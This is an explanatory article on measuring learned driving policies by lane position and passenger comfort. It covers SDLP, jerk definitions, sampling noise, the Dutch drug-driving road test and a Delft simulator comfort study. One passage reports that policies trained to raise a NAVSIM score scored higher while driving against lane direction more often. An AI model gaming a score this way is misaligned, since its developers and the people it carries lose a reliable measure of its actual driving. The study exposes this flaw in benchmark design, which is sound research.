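# Measuring how well a learned driving policy drives: lane position and passenger discomfort

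## What lane position and ride comfort measures record

An automated driving system uses input from cameras, radar or laser scanners to control how hard a car accelerates or brakes and how far it steers. In older systems, engineers wrote most of the rules by hand. A learned driving policy gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. It outputs either steering and speed commands or a planned path a few seconds long, which a separate controller then follows. The car it drives is called the ego vehicle.

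Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy to imitate about 35 hours of simulated driving in the streets of Parma, Italy. Twenty times a second, the policy receives an overhead image of the scene and returns accelerations and curvatures for the next 3.2 seconds. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, trained policies without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning (trial and error). These policies drove for two billion steps in a simulator called PufferDrive, with simple rewards based on events such as reaching a goal, colliding and leaving the road.

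### Why crash counts run out

Good policies rarely crash, so comparing two of them by counting crashes takes a lot of driving. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary from the American policy research institute, illustrates this with road deaths. Human drivers in the United States kill about one person per 100 million miles. A driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse.

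Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven about that far. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports a total of 271 million miles. For the 220.6 million miles to March 2026, Waymo gives a rate of 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or roughly three crashes, against a human benchmark of 0.23 per million. The gap is wide enough that three crashes can distinguish the fleet from human drivers, but three are too few to compare this year's software with last year's. If two versions differed by a tenth in how often they had a crash that injured anyone, a developer would need about 750 such crashes from each to distinguish the difference from chance. At Waymo's rate of 0.71 such crashes per million miles, each version would have to drive over a billion miles.

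Collision scores for different policies can be close together even when simulation supplies many miles of driving. Two of the PufferDrive policies, alike except in how they command the steering, collided in 0.48% and 0.49% of cases, with a spread of 0.02 points between training runs. *FeaXDrive* (2026) lists results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, where three of the planners score between 97.9 and 98.9 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The planner that scored 98.9 has the lowest total of the three, 82.4 against 84.0 and 88.3, because the total also counts staying on the road, making progress and comfort. Lane position and comfort are practical measures because every second of every drive yields a reading.

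### Position in the lane

A measure of lane position needs a reference line, usually the centre of the lane on a digital map. Take the point on that line nearest the car, (x₀, y₀), and let ψ₀ be the direction in which the line runs there. For a car at (x, y) with heading ψ:

- lateral offset: d = −(x − x₀) sin ψ₀ + (y − y₀) cos ψ₀, in metres, positive to the left
- heading error: e = ψ − ψ₀

On a straight road, the offset changes at the rate v sin e, where v is the car's speed and e is its heading error. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a heading error of one degree therefore drifts 35 cm sideways every second, so heading error indicates an offset before it builds up.

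Lane departure begins when the car's body crosses a lane line. For a car of width b that is roughly parallel to a lane of width B, this happens when |d| + b/2 > B/2, where d is the offset of the car's centre from the lane's centre. A 1.8 m wide car centred in a 3.5 m lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so a count of lane departures leaves out any drift smaller than that.

SDLP, the standard deviation of lateral position, does register it:

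SDLP = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (N − 1)]

Here d̄ is the car's average offset over N samples. Because the formula subtracts this average, SDLP is zero both for a car that holds a steady line half a metre left of centre and for one that stays exactly in the middle. The mean absolute offset differs between those two cars, but it is the same for a steady half-metre offset and for a weave whose absolute offset averages half a metre. All of these measures need a lane, so in the middle of a junction, or in the lane-free traffic that *Beyond Lanes* (2026) recorded on video, offset is undefined until someone chooses a reference line.

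### Acceleration, yaw rate and jerk

Comfort measures start from changes of motion, on the ground that passengers feel those and do not feel steady speed.

| Quantity | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | a_lon = dv/dt | m/s² |
| Yaw rate | ω = dψ/dt = vκ | rad/s |
| Lateral acceleration | a_lat = vω = v²κ | m/s² |
| Longitudinal and lateral jerk | j_lon = da_lon/dt, j_lat = da_lat/dt | m/s³ |

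Lateral acceleration is v²κ, where κ is the curvature, or one divided by the radius of the bend. In a short time dt, the car's direction turns through the angle ω dt, which adds a sideways velocity of vω dt. The lateral acceleration is therefore vω, which equals v²κ because ω = vκ. On a bend of 50 m radius, a car has a lateral acceleration of 2.0 m/s² at 10 m/s and 3.9 m/s² at 14 m/s. Drivers cut corners because a path across the inside of a bend curves less, which reduces the lateral acceleration but increases the lateral offset.

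Researchers do not all mean the same thing by jerk. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take each acceleration as the car's own axes give it and subtract the previous value, as in the table. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) differentiates the whole acceleration vector, whose axes turn with the car, and this brings in extra terms:

j_lon = d²v/dt² − vω² and j_lat = 2(dv/dt)ω + v(dω/dt)

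On the 50 m bend at a steady 10 m/s, the table's definition gives a longitudinal jerk of zero and the vector version gives −0.4 m/s³, although the push on the passenger never changes. The difference is almost half of the same framework's comfort threshold of 0.9 m/s³, beyond which motion counts as uncomfortable.

### Sampling and smoothing

Many recordings contain positions or speeds, and analysts compute jerk by taking differences between successive samples. Each round of differences magnifies the error in the samples. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, calculated this effect for positions sampled Δt apart, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of the error is σ/(√2 Δt) in speed and √6 σ/Δt² in acceleration. Taking one more difference gives √20 σ/Δt³ in jerk.

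With a position error of one centimetre and ten samples a second, those expressions give errors of 0.07 m/s in speed, 2.4 m/s² in acceleration and 45 m/s³ in jerk. Measured this way, even a parked car would appear to far exceed any comfort threshold. Sampling twice a second reduces the jerk error to 0.36 m/s³, but a real jolt lasting a fifth of a second can fall between samples. Successive errors in real recordings tend to be similar, which reduces the amplification. Thiemann and colleagues found this problem in NGSIM, a set of California freeway recordings made by cameras on tall buildings. In the earliest of these, two thirds of the accelerations lay beyond ±3 m/s², as if drivers switched between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second.

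The usual remedy is to average each value with its neighbours. Thiemann and colleagues used weights that fall off exponentially with time, and chose a width of 0.5 seconds for positions, 1 second for speeds and 4 seconds for accelerations. They acknowledged that there is no general rule for choosing these widths. The width strongly affects the measured acceleration. For a car that weaves with a period of three seconds, their 4-second filter would leave about 1.4% of the true lateral acceleration, and a 1-second filter would leave about 19%.

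Some driving data is already smoothed when the analyst receives it. PufferDrive takes its scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose tracks come from software that used both earlier and later sensor frames to estimate each vehicle's position. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that this step suppresses abrupt braking and sideways oscillation along with the noise. They filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter and found that the dataset underrepresents abrupt decelerations. Part of the gap may reflect newer driving software, since they filmed in 2023 and the dataset predates 2021. Even so, any comfort figure for the vehicles in that dataset probably overstates comfort somewhat.

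Simulators have no camera noise, but their discrete updates can distort measured jerk. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the controllers behind *OSC2Runner* (2026) update their commands every 0.05 seconds, so acceleration changes in jumps. A jump of 1 m/s² over one update gives a jerk of 20 m/s³, and here too the jerk curve made sense only after filtering.

Some researchers use jerk to check the quality of their data rather than the driving. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) averages GPS readings over one second, then uses the share of samples with excessive jerk to measure how clean the recording is. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) does the same and also counts how often jerk changes sign. One study may therefore treat a jerk value as measurement error while another treats the same value as passenger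 discomfort. Jerk figures are hard to compare across studies unless the sampling interval and filter are reported.

### A lane change in three seconds and in six

An exact curve avoids the noise and shows how comfort and lane position can pull apart. Let a car on a straight road, at constant forward speed, move W = 3.5 m sideways in T seconds along

y(t) = W[t/T − sin(2πt/T)/2π]

It begins and ends with no lateral speed or acceleration. Its second derivative, the lateral acceleration, is (2πW/T²) sin(2πt/T), and its third, the jerk, is (4π²W/T³) cos(2πt/T). The peaks are therefore 2πW/T² and 4π²W/T³, which are about 2.4 m/s² and 5.1 m/s³ for T = 3 s, and 0.61 m/s² and 0.64 m/s³ for T = 6 s. Doubling T cuts the peak acceleration to a quarter and the peak jerk to an eighth.

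The slower lane change also keeps the car more than half a metre from the nearest lane centre for 2.5 seconds, about twice as long as the 1.2 seconds for the quicker one. A score that penalises time off-centre therefore favours the three-second lane change, while one that penalises jerk favours the six-second lane change, and no value of T is best on both.

The measured duration of a real lane change depends on which part of it is timed. Thiemann and colleagues timed how long the car's body overlapped two lanes in 1,105 lane changes from the NGSIM recordings. The most common value was about 3 seconds and the mean was 4.0. They thought 5 to 6 seconds was realistic for the whole manoeuvre, including preparation. On the curve above, a car 1.8 m wide overlaps both lanes for only 27% of T, so even the six-second lane change is quick by this measure, with an overlap of 1.6 seconds.

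### From a drive to a number

An evaluator has to reduce the hundreds or thousands of readings from a drive to a single number. The table shows five ways of doing this for the lateral jerk of a one-minute drive that is perfectly steady except for one lane change.

| Summary of lateral jerk | 3-second change | 6-second change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value, Σ\|jᵢ\|/N | 0.16 m/s³ | 0.04 m/s³ |
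| Root mean square, √(Σjᵢ²/N) | 0.81 m/s³ | 0.14 m/s³ |
| Peak, max \|jᵢ\| | 5.1 m/s³ | 0.64 m/s³ |
| Share of time above 0.9 m/s³ | 4.4% | 0% |
| Pass or fail at 0.9 m/s³ | fail | pass |

The gentler change has the better value in every row, by a factor of four for the mean and eight for the peak. The mean also depends on the driving recorded around the event. A second minute of steady driving would halve the mean but not change the peak. The root mean square falls more slowly as steady driving is added, because squaring gives large values more weight. The peak records the worst moment, but it depends on a single sample, and noise distorts it more than the other measures.

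Calculating the share of time a car spends over a threshold requires a rule for which time steps to count. Rothenhäusler and colleagues exclude every step after a car has reached its goal or the simulator has removed it, because otherwise a policy could improve its result by finishing early. The share does not record how far the car exceeded the threshold.

A pass-or-fail comfort check discards the most information. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that the check failed in only 0.14% of cases across the NAVSIM planners they tested. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports comfort scores so close to the maximum for all five of its planners that they hardly separate them. The ride can still differ between policies that score alike. On another benchmark, nuPlan, Zhu and colleagues compared the policy Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning. Its average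 peak longitudinal jerk rose by 0.14 m/s³ when the other cars replayed recorded traffic and by 0.21 m/s³ when they reacted to the policy's car, while the comfort pass rate barely changed. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) points out that under stricter limits, a marginal overshoot counts as much as a violent one, and a car that barely moves passes.

### Planned motion and driven motion

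The same policy can also score quite differently depending on whether its outputs move the car. In open-loop evaluation, the policy runs on a recorded scene without controlling the car, and its output is compared with what happened. The usual measure is trajectory error, the average distance between the predicted positions and those of the human driver. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives the car, in simulation or on the road, so a small mistake changes what it senses next, and mistakes can accumulate.

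Many papers report both open-loop and closed-loop results. *MomADv2* (2026) reports displacement error and predicted collisions on recorded drives, and a closed-loop score that rewards progress along a route and deducts for collisions and traffic violations. NAVSIM falls between the two. A simulated controller follows one four-second plan while the surrounding traffic replays its recording, and the policy cannot react to where the car ends up. Zhu and colleagues class this as open-loop, but *FeaXDrive* labels its table of NAVSIM results "closed-loop", so readers cannot tell from the label alone how a planner was tested.

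Ceresini and colleagues measured how much smoothness can differ between a policy's plans and the commands the car carries out. Their policy makes a new plan every 0.05 seconds and carries out only the first command of each. The mean absolute longitudinal jerk was 0.07 m/s³ within a single plan but 1.32 m/s³ across the commands carried out, about 19 times as much. Each plan was smooth, but successive plans differed slightly, and an average difference of 0.066 m/s² every 0.05 seconds is enough to produce the higher figure. Both figures describe commands, and the simulated car's response to them could make the ride smoother than the higher figure suggests.

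Zhu and colleagues found the opposite difference. Reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans of a policy called ReCogDrive-2B from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². NAVSIM's simulated controller smoothed out most of this increase, so the average peak in the driven motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The controller also affects closed-loop results. With it, reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of another policy, Qwen-Drive, by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly along each plan, the same training lowered the score by 0.388.

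### Proxies

Lateral offset and jerk are proxies for good driving, which is harder to measure. They are useful as long as low values mostly go with good driving. A car that wanders in its lane is often badly driven, but a driver who moves over to give a cyclist room also has a large offset. High jerk usually means rough handling, but a necessary emergency stop also produces it.

Such exceptions matter more when developers train policies to raise the score than when they only use it to describe a policy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Zhu and colleagues tested for this with NAVSIM's original score, which gives no weight to driving on the correct side. They built 42 pairs of plans that matched closely in everything the score counts, except that one plan in each pair ran against the direction of its lane, for 8.8 m on average. The mean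 difference in score was 0.00002. After training on this score, two versions of ReCogDrive scored higher but kept to the correct direction less often. A third policy, NoRD, trained on the same score and improved on both, so training can worsen behaviour that a score leaves out but does not always do so.

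## The on-road drug-driving test: weaving as a measure of driving quality

Researchers who study medicines use lane position as a proxy for safe driving, so that they can find out whether a sleeping pill or an antihistamine makes people dangerous at the wheel before crashes happen. In the 1980s, a group in the Netherlands developed a standard road test whose main result is the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP). *A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 75 studies have used the test.

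### An hour in the slow lane

The driver takes a specially equipped car along about 100 km of highway in ordinary traffic for about an hour, and is told to keep to 95 km/h and hold a steady position in the right-hand lane. A driving instructor with a second set of pedals sits alongside, and either of them can end the drive if it seems unsafe. A camera on the roof tracks the car's distance to the painted line on the left of the lane (Verster and Mets, 2009, *Psychoactive Medication and Traffic Safety*). The system stores this distance four times a second, or about 15,000 times per drive. SDLP can be calculated from this distance just as well as from the offset from the lane's centre.

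Researchers then delete overtaking and any stretch where traffic or the road disturbed the driver. At Maastricht University they calculate a standard deviation s for each 5 km segment and combine the 20 segments. If the segments hold equal numbers of readings, the result is

SDLP = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₂₀²)/20]

Utrecht University treats the whole drive as one segment. Suppose a car stays exactly 20 cm left of centre for 50 km and then exactly 20 cm right of centre for another 50 km. Its SDLP is zero by the Maastricht method and 20 cm by the Utrecht method. The two methods' results differ less on real drives. *Validating lane drifts as a predictive measure* (Vinckenbosch, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on 194 people and found that their results had a correlation of 0.89 after a placebo and 0.84 after the sleeping pill zopiclone.

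The deletions matter as much as the formula. The table gives six invented readings of lateral offset for each of three cars.

| Car | Offsets (m) | Mean offset | SDLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, off centre | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 m | 0 |
| Weaving about the centre | 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.33 m |
| Moves over once for a stopped lorry | 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.13 m | 0.21 m |

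The third car does something sensible and still gets a high SDLP, unless someone removes the two readings beside the lorry.

### Centimetres of weaving and blood alcohol

An SDLP of 20 cm does not by itself show whether a driver is safe, so researchers calibrated SDLP against alcohol, whose effect on crash risk was already known from large studies of real crashes. In the original calibration, from 1987, 24 social drinkers drove a 25 km closed course at 90 km/h, once sober and again at four blood alcohol levels up to 1.2 g/L. The researchers fitted a curve to the results and used it to estimate the increase in SDLP at three common legal alcohol limits. Jongen and colleagues and *On-the-road driving performance and driving-related skills in older untreated insomnia patients* (Leufkens, Ramaekers and colleagues, 2014) give slightly different increases from those in Verster and Mets.

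| Blood alcohol | Increase in SDLP: Jongen and colleagues, Leufkens and colleagues | Increase in SDLP: Verster and Mets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g/L | 2.4 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 0.8 g/L | 4.2 cm | 4.1 cm |
| 1.0 g/L | 5.1 cm | 5.3 cm |

Jongen and colleagues describe the relationship as exponential, so each extra unit of alcohol should add more weaving than the one before. The right-hand column fits that description. The middle column rises less steeply in its last step than in the step before, so its three values cannot all lie on one exponential curve. This matters little in practice because most drug studies use only the first row. They count a medicine as impairing if it raises average SDLP by more than 2.4 cm, the increase at 0.5 g/L, which is the drink-driving limit in most countries.

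Jongen and colleagues checked that threshold against nine later studies on public highways, in which 182 people drove once after alcohol and once after a placebo. Average SDLP rose by 2.5 cm (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), from 19.6 to 22.1 cm, and the increase in individual studies ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 cm. The true effect of 0.5 g/L may be somewhat larger, because the drivers started at or below that level and their blood alcohol fell during the drive. In the data that Vinckenbosch and colleagues pooled, sleep deprivation added 3.4 cm, and 20 mg of the sleeping pill zolpidem, taken four hours before the drive, added 9.9 cm.

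### Repeatability, and differences between drivers

A person's SDLP is fairly stable from one drive to the next. Leufkens and colleagues put the average correlation between repeated tests at 0.85, with individual studies between 0.7 and 0.9. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Standard Deviation of Lane Position*, Marcotte, Roberts and colleagues used a seven-minute drive on a desktop simulator and found a correlation of 0.74 between tests about three months apart. In another group, which included people with cognitive impairments, they found a correlation of 0.86 between tests an average of 20 months apart.

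Leufkens and colleagues report that 219 healthy volunteers on placebo had an average SDLP of 18.2 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.1 cm between people. With that spread and a correlation of 0.85 between drives, two sober drives by the same person would still differ by more than 2.4 cm about one time in six. In the pooled alcohol studies, 47% of drivers got worse by more than 2.4 cm and 2% improved by more than that, so alcohol plainly has an effect. But the 2.4 cm threshold applies to group averages, and Jongen and colleagues warn that nobody has formally validated it for individual drivers.

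Weaving also varies more among sober people than 0.5 g/L of alcohol changes it in any one of them. A sober volunteer one standard deviation above the average weaves by 21.3 cm, while the average volunteer with 0.5 g/L of alcohol would weave by about 20.6 cm. Vinckenbosch and colleagues do not assume that a higher sober SDLP means a worse driver. According to Verster and Roth (2011), in *Standard operation procedures for conducting the on-the-road driving test*, the effect of a drug does not depend on the driver's sober SDLP.

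This limits how well the alcohol scale can be used to judge a learned driving policy. An SDLP of 21 cm does not mean that a policy is as impaired as a driver over the legal alcohol limit, nor is a policy with 15 cm necessarily safer than a person with 18 cm. A rise of 2.4 cm on the same road after a software update is closer to what the test was designed to detect. Even then, the calibration comes from people who were drunk, drugged or short of sleep, and software can fail in ways unrelated to drowsiness.

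### Weaving and crashes

The test produces almost no crashes, so the evidence that SDLP predicts them comes from comparing it with crash statistics. Vinckenbosch and colleagues cite evidence that the increases in SDLP from alcohol and various drugs correlate strongly with the increases in crash risk from the same substances. They conclude that SDLP both measures impairment and predicts crash risk. They also report the objection that the link is indirect, since a crash may come from a few seconds of sleep or distraction that barely affect an hour's average. Because the correlation is across substances and doses, it does not give the crash risk of a particular car with a particular SDLP.

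Verster and Roth (2014), in *Excursions out-of-lane versus standard deviation of lateral position as outcome measure*, found that counting how often the car leaves its lane is much less useful than measuring SDLP. The car never left the lane in 43 of the 84 drives in which SDLP had risen by more than 2.4 cm, but left it at least once in 27 of the 129 drives with a smaller change. This is because leaving the lane depends heavily on the car's average position. If a 1.8 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane has normally distributed offsets, an average position half a metre off centre and an ordinary SDLP of 18 cm, it is over the line 2.6% of the time. The same car centred in the lane with an SDLP of 28 cm, the average after 20 mg of zolpidem, is over the line only 0.2% of the time.

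Vinckenbosch and colleagues tested another candidate measure, the "lane drift", on 717 drives by 315 people. When they defined it as staying more than a metre from the driver's average position for eight seconds, they found 14 drifts after drugs, alcohol or sleep loss and 3 in the comparison drives, too few to separate impaired from unimpaired driving. A looser definition, any sideways movement of more than a metre within eight seconds, gave 1,646 drifts in the impaired drives and 470 in the comparison drives. This count correlated with SDLP at 0.77, so it added little information.

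A driver can have a low SDLP and still drive badly in other ways. Verster and Mets describe an experiment in which 18 recreational users of MDMA (ecstasy) wove less on the drug than on placebo. But the drug made them worse at a second test, in which they had to follow a car that slowed down and sped up.

### Where people place the car

The drug test asks for a steady position, and on a highway with the overtaking cut out that is a reasonable request. Elsewhere, competent drivers move about in their lane on purpose. When they cut a curve, they start towards the outside and pass close to the inside edge halfway round. If the lane's centre has radius R and turns through an angle θ, and the driver uses a distance s on each side of the centre, the radius of the path becomes

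R′ = R + s(1 + cos(θ/2))/(1 − cos(θ/2))

A driver who can move half a metre to each side can noticeably reduce lateral acceleration in a short bend. If the road turns through 30° with a radius of 50 m, the driver can follow a path with a radius of 79 m, which lowers the lateral acceleration at 10 m/s from 2.0 to 1.3 m/s². If the road turns through 90°, the path's radius increases only to 53 m and the driver gains very little.

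Drivers also move off the centre of the lane because of other vehicles. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) cites seven studies in which they did this for oncoming traffic. Where traffic keeps right, they move towards the right edge of the lane, on straights as well as in curves, and further for heavy vehicles such as lorries. Rossner, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *I Also Care in Manual Driving*, studied how the type, position and number of oncoming vehicles affect this shift on straight rural roads. In a left-hand bend, the shift conflicts with the habit of cutting the curve, because the inside of the curve is next to the oncoming lane. Parked cars call for a shift the other way, to leave room for an opening door or someone stepping out.

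Normal lane position in a bend varies, even when the road is empty. In a National Academies Press book, researchers defined normal driving in a curve partly by the driver's own offset on the straight before it. They assumed that someone who holds their lane position loosely on the straight will do much the same in the bend.

### What passengers prefer

A passenger might still want an automated car to stay in the middle of the lane, even if human drivers do not. In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2025) drove 24 people along a copy of a six-mile British road in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person experienced three driving styles. One came from a learned controller trained on ten people's driving, which mostly stayed near the lane centre even though those people had cut the curves. The other two were recordings of real drivers,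 one defensive and one aggressive. The participants rated comfort and naturalness from −5 to +5 on 24 stretches of road.

Peng (2024), in *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving*, reports that participants found both human styles more comfortable and more natural than the learned controller, and the defensive style the most comfortable. Exact centring may not be the reason, because the controller also looked only one second ahead, changed speed often, and sometimes commanded accelerations that the simulator could not reproduce.

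Peng and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a statistical model of the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in the largest lateral acceleration was associated with a 0.93-point drop in comfort. The same increase in the largest lateral offset was associated with a drop of 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero. They also compared each style with the participant's own driving on the same road. The abstract lists a lateral offset similar to the participant's own among the factors that improved the ratings, but in the model that effect was not statistically significant for comfort or naturalness.

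The model is a weak test of centring because it gives each controller its own baseline, which can absorb a general dislike of a car that always keeps to the middle. It is also weak because the paper defines offset from the centre of the road, not the lane, so on a two-way road the largest value probably marks when the car was nearest the kerb. The simulated road also had no moving traffic, which is when shifting within the lane has the clearest purpose. Earlier experiments on automated driving did include oncoming vehicles, and passengers responded better when the car moved away from these vehicles within its lane.

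So the evidence that passengers have a preference is strongest where the shift has a visible reason, and there is little sign that they mind distance from the centre as such. Weaving is different from a steady offset, and engineers can reduce it without forcing the car into the middle of the lane. In *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026) analysed over 36 million miles of everyday driving by more than 3,800 people. Lane keeping assistance consistently reduced the variation in lateral position without changing the average offset. Some of that reduction could be due to easier roads, if drivers mostly used the system on them.

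Scoring a learned policy on weaving still requires deciding which sideways movements were deliberate. In the Dutch test, researchers go through each recording and remove the deliberate movements. An automatic benchmark needs a rule for identifying them, and a fixed limit on distance from the lane centre cannot do this.

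## The Delft simulator experiment on acceleration, jerk and discomfort

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands in which people rated short pushes in a simulator. The ratings got much worse as acceleration rose, but slightly better as jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) rose. Comfort scores for automated driving are based on the assumption that passengers dislike both more as they increase. The jerk result is the opposite of what that assumption predicts, and limits on jerk are based on the same assumption.

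### 136 short pushes

The participants were 23 university staff and students with an average age of 29. Each sat in the driver's seat of the front half of a Toyota Yaris, mounted on a moving platform. They acted as passengers, with their eyes closed and their hands on their laps, and wore a seat belt and a neck brace. The platform pushed them forwards, backwards, left or right, 136 times in random order. After each push, they rated their discomfort with a number. A medium push during training counted as 100, so a push that felt twice as uncomfortable was rated 200.

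Because people use such numbers differently, the participants also wrote down which number they would give to each of seven labels: "Excellent", "Very good", "Good", "So-so", "Bad", "Very bad" and "Terrible". For each person, the researchers fitted the curve

number = a nᵇ

where n is the label's place in the list, from 1 for "Excellent" to 7 for "Terrible". Solving for n gives (number/a)^(1/b), which puts everyone's ratings on the same seven-point scale.

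The acceleration in each push followed either one full cycle of a sine wave or a zigzag of straight lines. The platform accelerated one way, then equally hard the other way, and came to rest a short distance from where it began. A "forward" push therefore included as much backward acceleration as forward, which makes the two directions harder to compare.

De Winkel and colleagues wanted to cover the accelerations and jerks of ordinary driving. They chose six peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s², since the 99th percentile in their own recordings from The Hague was 2.2 m/s². For jerk, an earlier study of everyday driving had found a 99th percentile of 2.6 m/s³, but only after smoothing that might have removed the worst jolts, so they chose six peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³.

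The platform could move only 51 cm from its centre and no faster than 0.81 m/s, so it could reproduce only 15 of the 36 combinations of acceleration and jerk as sine waves and 19 as zigzags. Over four directions, that makes 136 pushes. The platform could not reproduce the combinations that required long, strong pushes. A push peaking at 2 m/s² could last a second at most, whereas a car braking from 50 km/h at that rate takes about seven seconds to stop.

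### The ratings

For a forward push in the shape of a sine wave, the model fitted to everyone's ratings is

rating = β₀ + 2.297A − 0.052J

where A is the peak acceleration in m/s², J is the peak jerk in m/s³ and β₀ is a constant. A higher rating means more discomfort. An extra 0.5 m/s² of acceleration makes the rating worse by 1.15 steps on the seven-point scale. Raising the jerk all the way from 1 to 15 m/s³ improves it by 0.73 steps. For sideways pushes, the coefficient of A is 0.690 higher, so the same acceleration causes more discomfort. The researchers had expected this because a car seat supports the body less well from the side. Zigzag pushes were more comfortable than sine waves with the same peaks, by 0.6 steps at 1 m/s².

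De Winkel and colleagues then estimated the upper limit of each label with another model, which does not assume that the seven labels are equally far apart. The table gives these limits as peak accelerations, in m/s², for sine-wave pushes with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

| Label | Forward | Backward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
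| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 2.02 | above 1.87 |

The researchers suggest "So-so" as the limit of acceptable acceleration. They set each rating's threshold at the acceleration where the log-odds of a rating at least that good are 0.5, a probability of 62%. The "So-so" threshold for a forward push is 1.23 m/s², so a typical participant would have a 38% chance of rating a push of that strength "Bad" or worse.

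The two ends of the table are less reliable than the middle. No push exceeded 2 m/s², so the forward and backward thresholds for "Terrible" are extrapolations. The sideways limit for "Excellent", 0.03 m/s², is close to zero only because this model lowers every sideways threshold by the same 0.25 m/s². In the first model, people tolerate about 77% as much acceleration sideways as forwards, so the gap between directions grows with acceleration. That would put the sideways limits at 0.22 m/s² for "Excellent" and 0.95 m/s² for "So-so".

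### Why more jerk went with less discomfort

In a sine-wave push, the peak acceleration A, the peak jerk J and the duration T are tied together:

T = 2πA/J

At a fixed peak acceleration, higher jerk therefore makes the push shorter. It also makes the platform move much less, because the distance it travels is 2πA³/J². The table shows this for the lowest acceleration in the experiment, 0.4 m/s².

| Peak jerk | Duration | Distance moved |
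|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s³ | 2.5 s | 40 cm |
| 4 m/s³ | 0.63 s | 2.5 cm |
| 15 m/s³ | 0.17 s | 0.2 cm |

Participants compared a slow push of 40 cm with an abrupt one of 2 mm, and some may have minded the abrupt one less because it was so short. The negative coefficient for jerk therefore combines the effects of a more abrupt push and a shorter one, which the experiment cannot separate.

Participants also differed in how they responded to jerk. In models fitted to each person separately, higher jerk went with less discomfort for 12 people and more discomfort for 6, and had no clear effect for the other 5. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the difference. Afterwards, some participants said that the sharpest pushes were too brief to bother them, while others said that a stronger kick was worse. By contrast, higher acceleration went with more discomfort for 22 of the 23 participants.

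De Winkel and colleagues say that higher jerk may still add to discomfort, and that researchers may need to consider jerk and duration together. They did not test accelerations that switch on or off almost at once, as in abrupt braking, where jerk can be extreme. Their participants found it uncomfortable not to know what was coming, so a view of the road might have improved the ratings.

The result is stronger evidence against a fixed limit on peak jerk. Every push in the experiment had a peak jerk of at least 1 m/s³, so all 136 would exceed a comfort threshold of 0.9 m/s³ applied without smoothing. These include forward pushes of 0.4 m/s², which fall under "Very good" in the table of thresholds.

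Developers nevertheless penalise jerk when they train driving policies. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) describes a policy whose reward falls with both acceleration and jerk. The paper justifies the jerk penalty by citing a strong correlation between jerk and perceived ride quality, but explains the correlation by saying that high jerk tends to be brief and so reduces discomfort. That explanation is a reason not to use a penalty that ignores how long the jerk lasts.

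### The vibration standard

Engineers could already calculate discomfort from acceleration using ISO 2631, the international standard on whole-body vibration. The method filters the acceleration to give some frequencies more weight than others, then takes the root mean square of the filtered acceleration over the whole recording.

De Winkel and colleagues used this figure to predict each participant's ratings. The median adjusted R², the share of variation in a person's ratings that the prediction accounts for, was only 0.24, and a quarter of participants had values of 0.01 or less.

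Averaging over time suits continuous vibration better than a single push, but de Winkel and colleagues mainly blamed the filter. The ratings followed peak acceleration closely, but the filtered figure had a correlation of only 0.49 with peak acceleration. As they applied it, the standard also predicted more discomfort at higher frequencies, whereas participants reported less.

Another part of ISO 2631, designed to predict harm to the spine from shocks, did much better, with a median adjusted R² of 0.61. It estimates how the lower spine responds to the motion and combines the peaks Aᵢ of that response into a dose:

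D = (A₁⁶ + A₂⁶ + …)^(1/6)

The sixth power makes the dose depend almost entirely on the largest peak. Peaks of 1 and 0.5 together give a dose of 1.003, compared with 1 for the larger peak alone. A model of how the inner ear and brain register acceleration did about as well, at 0.64, and its output also closely followed peak acceleration.

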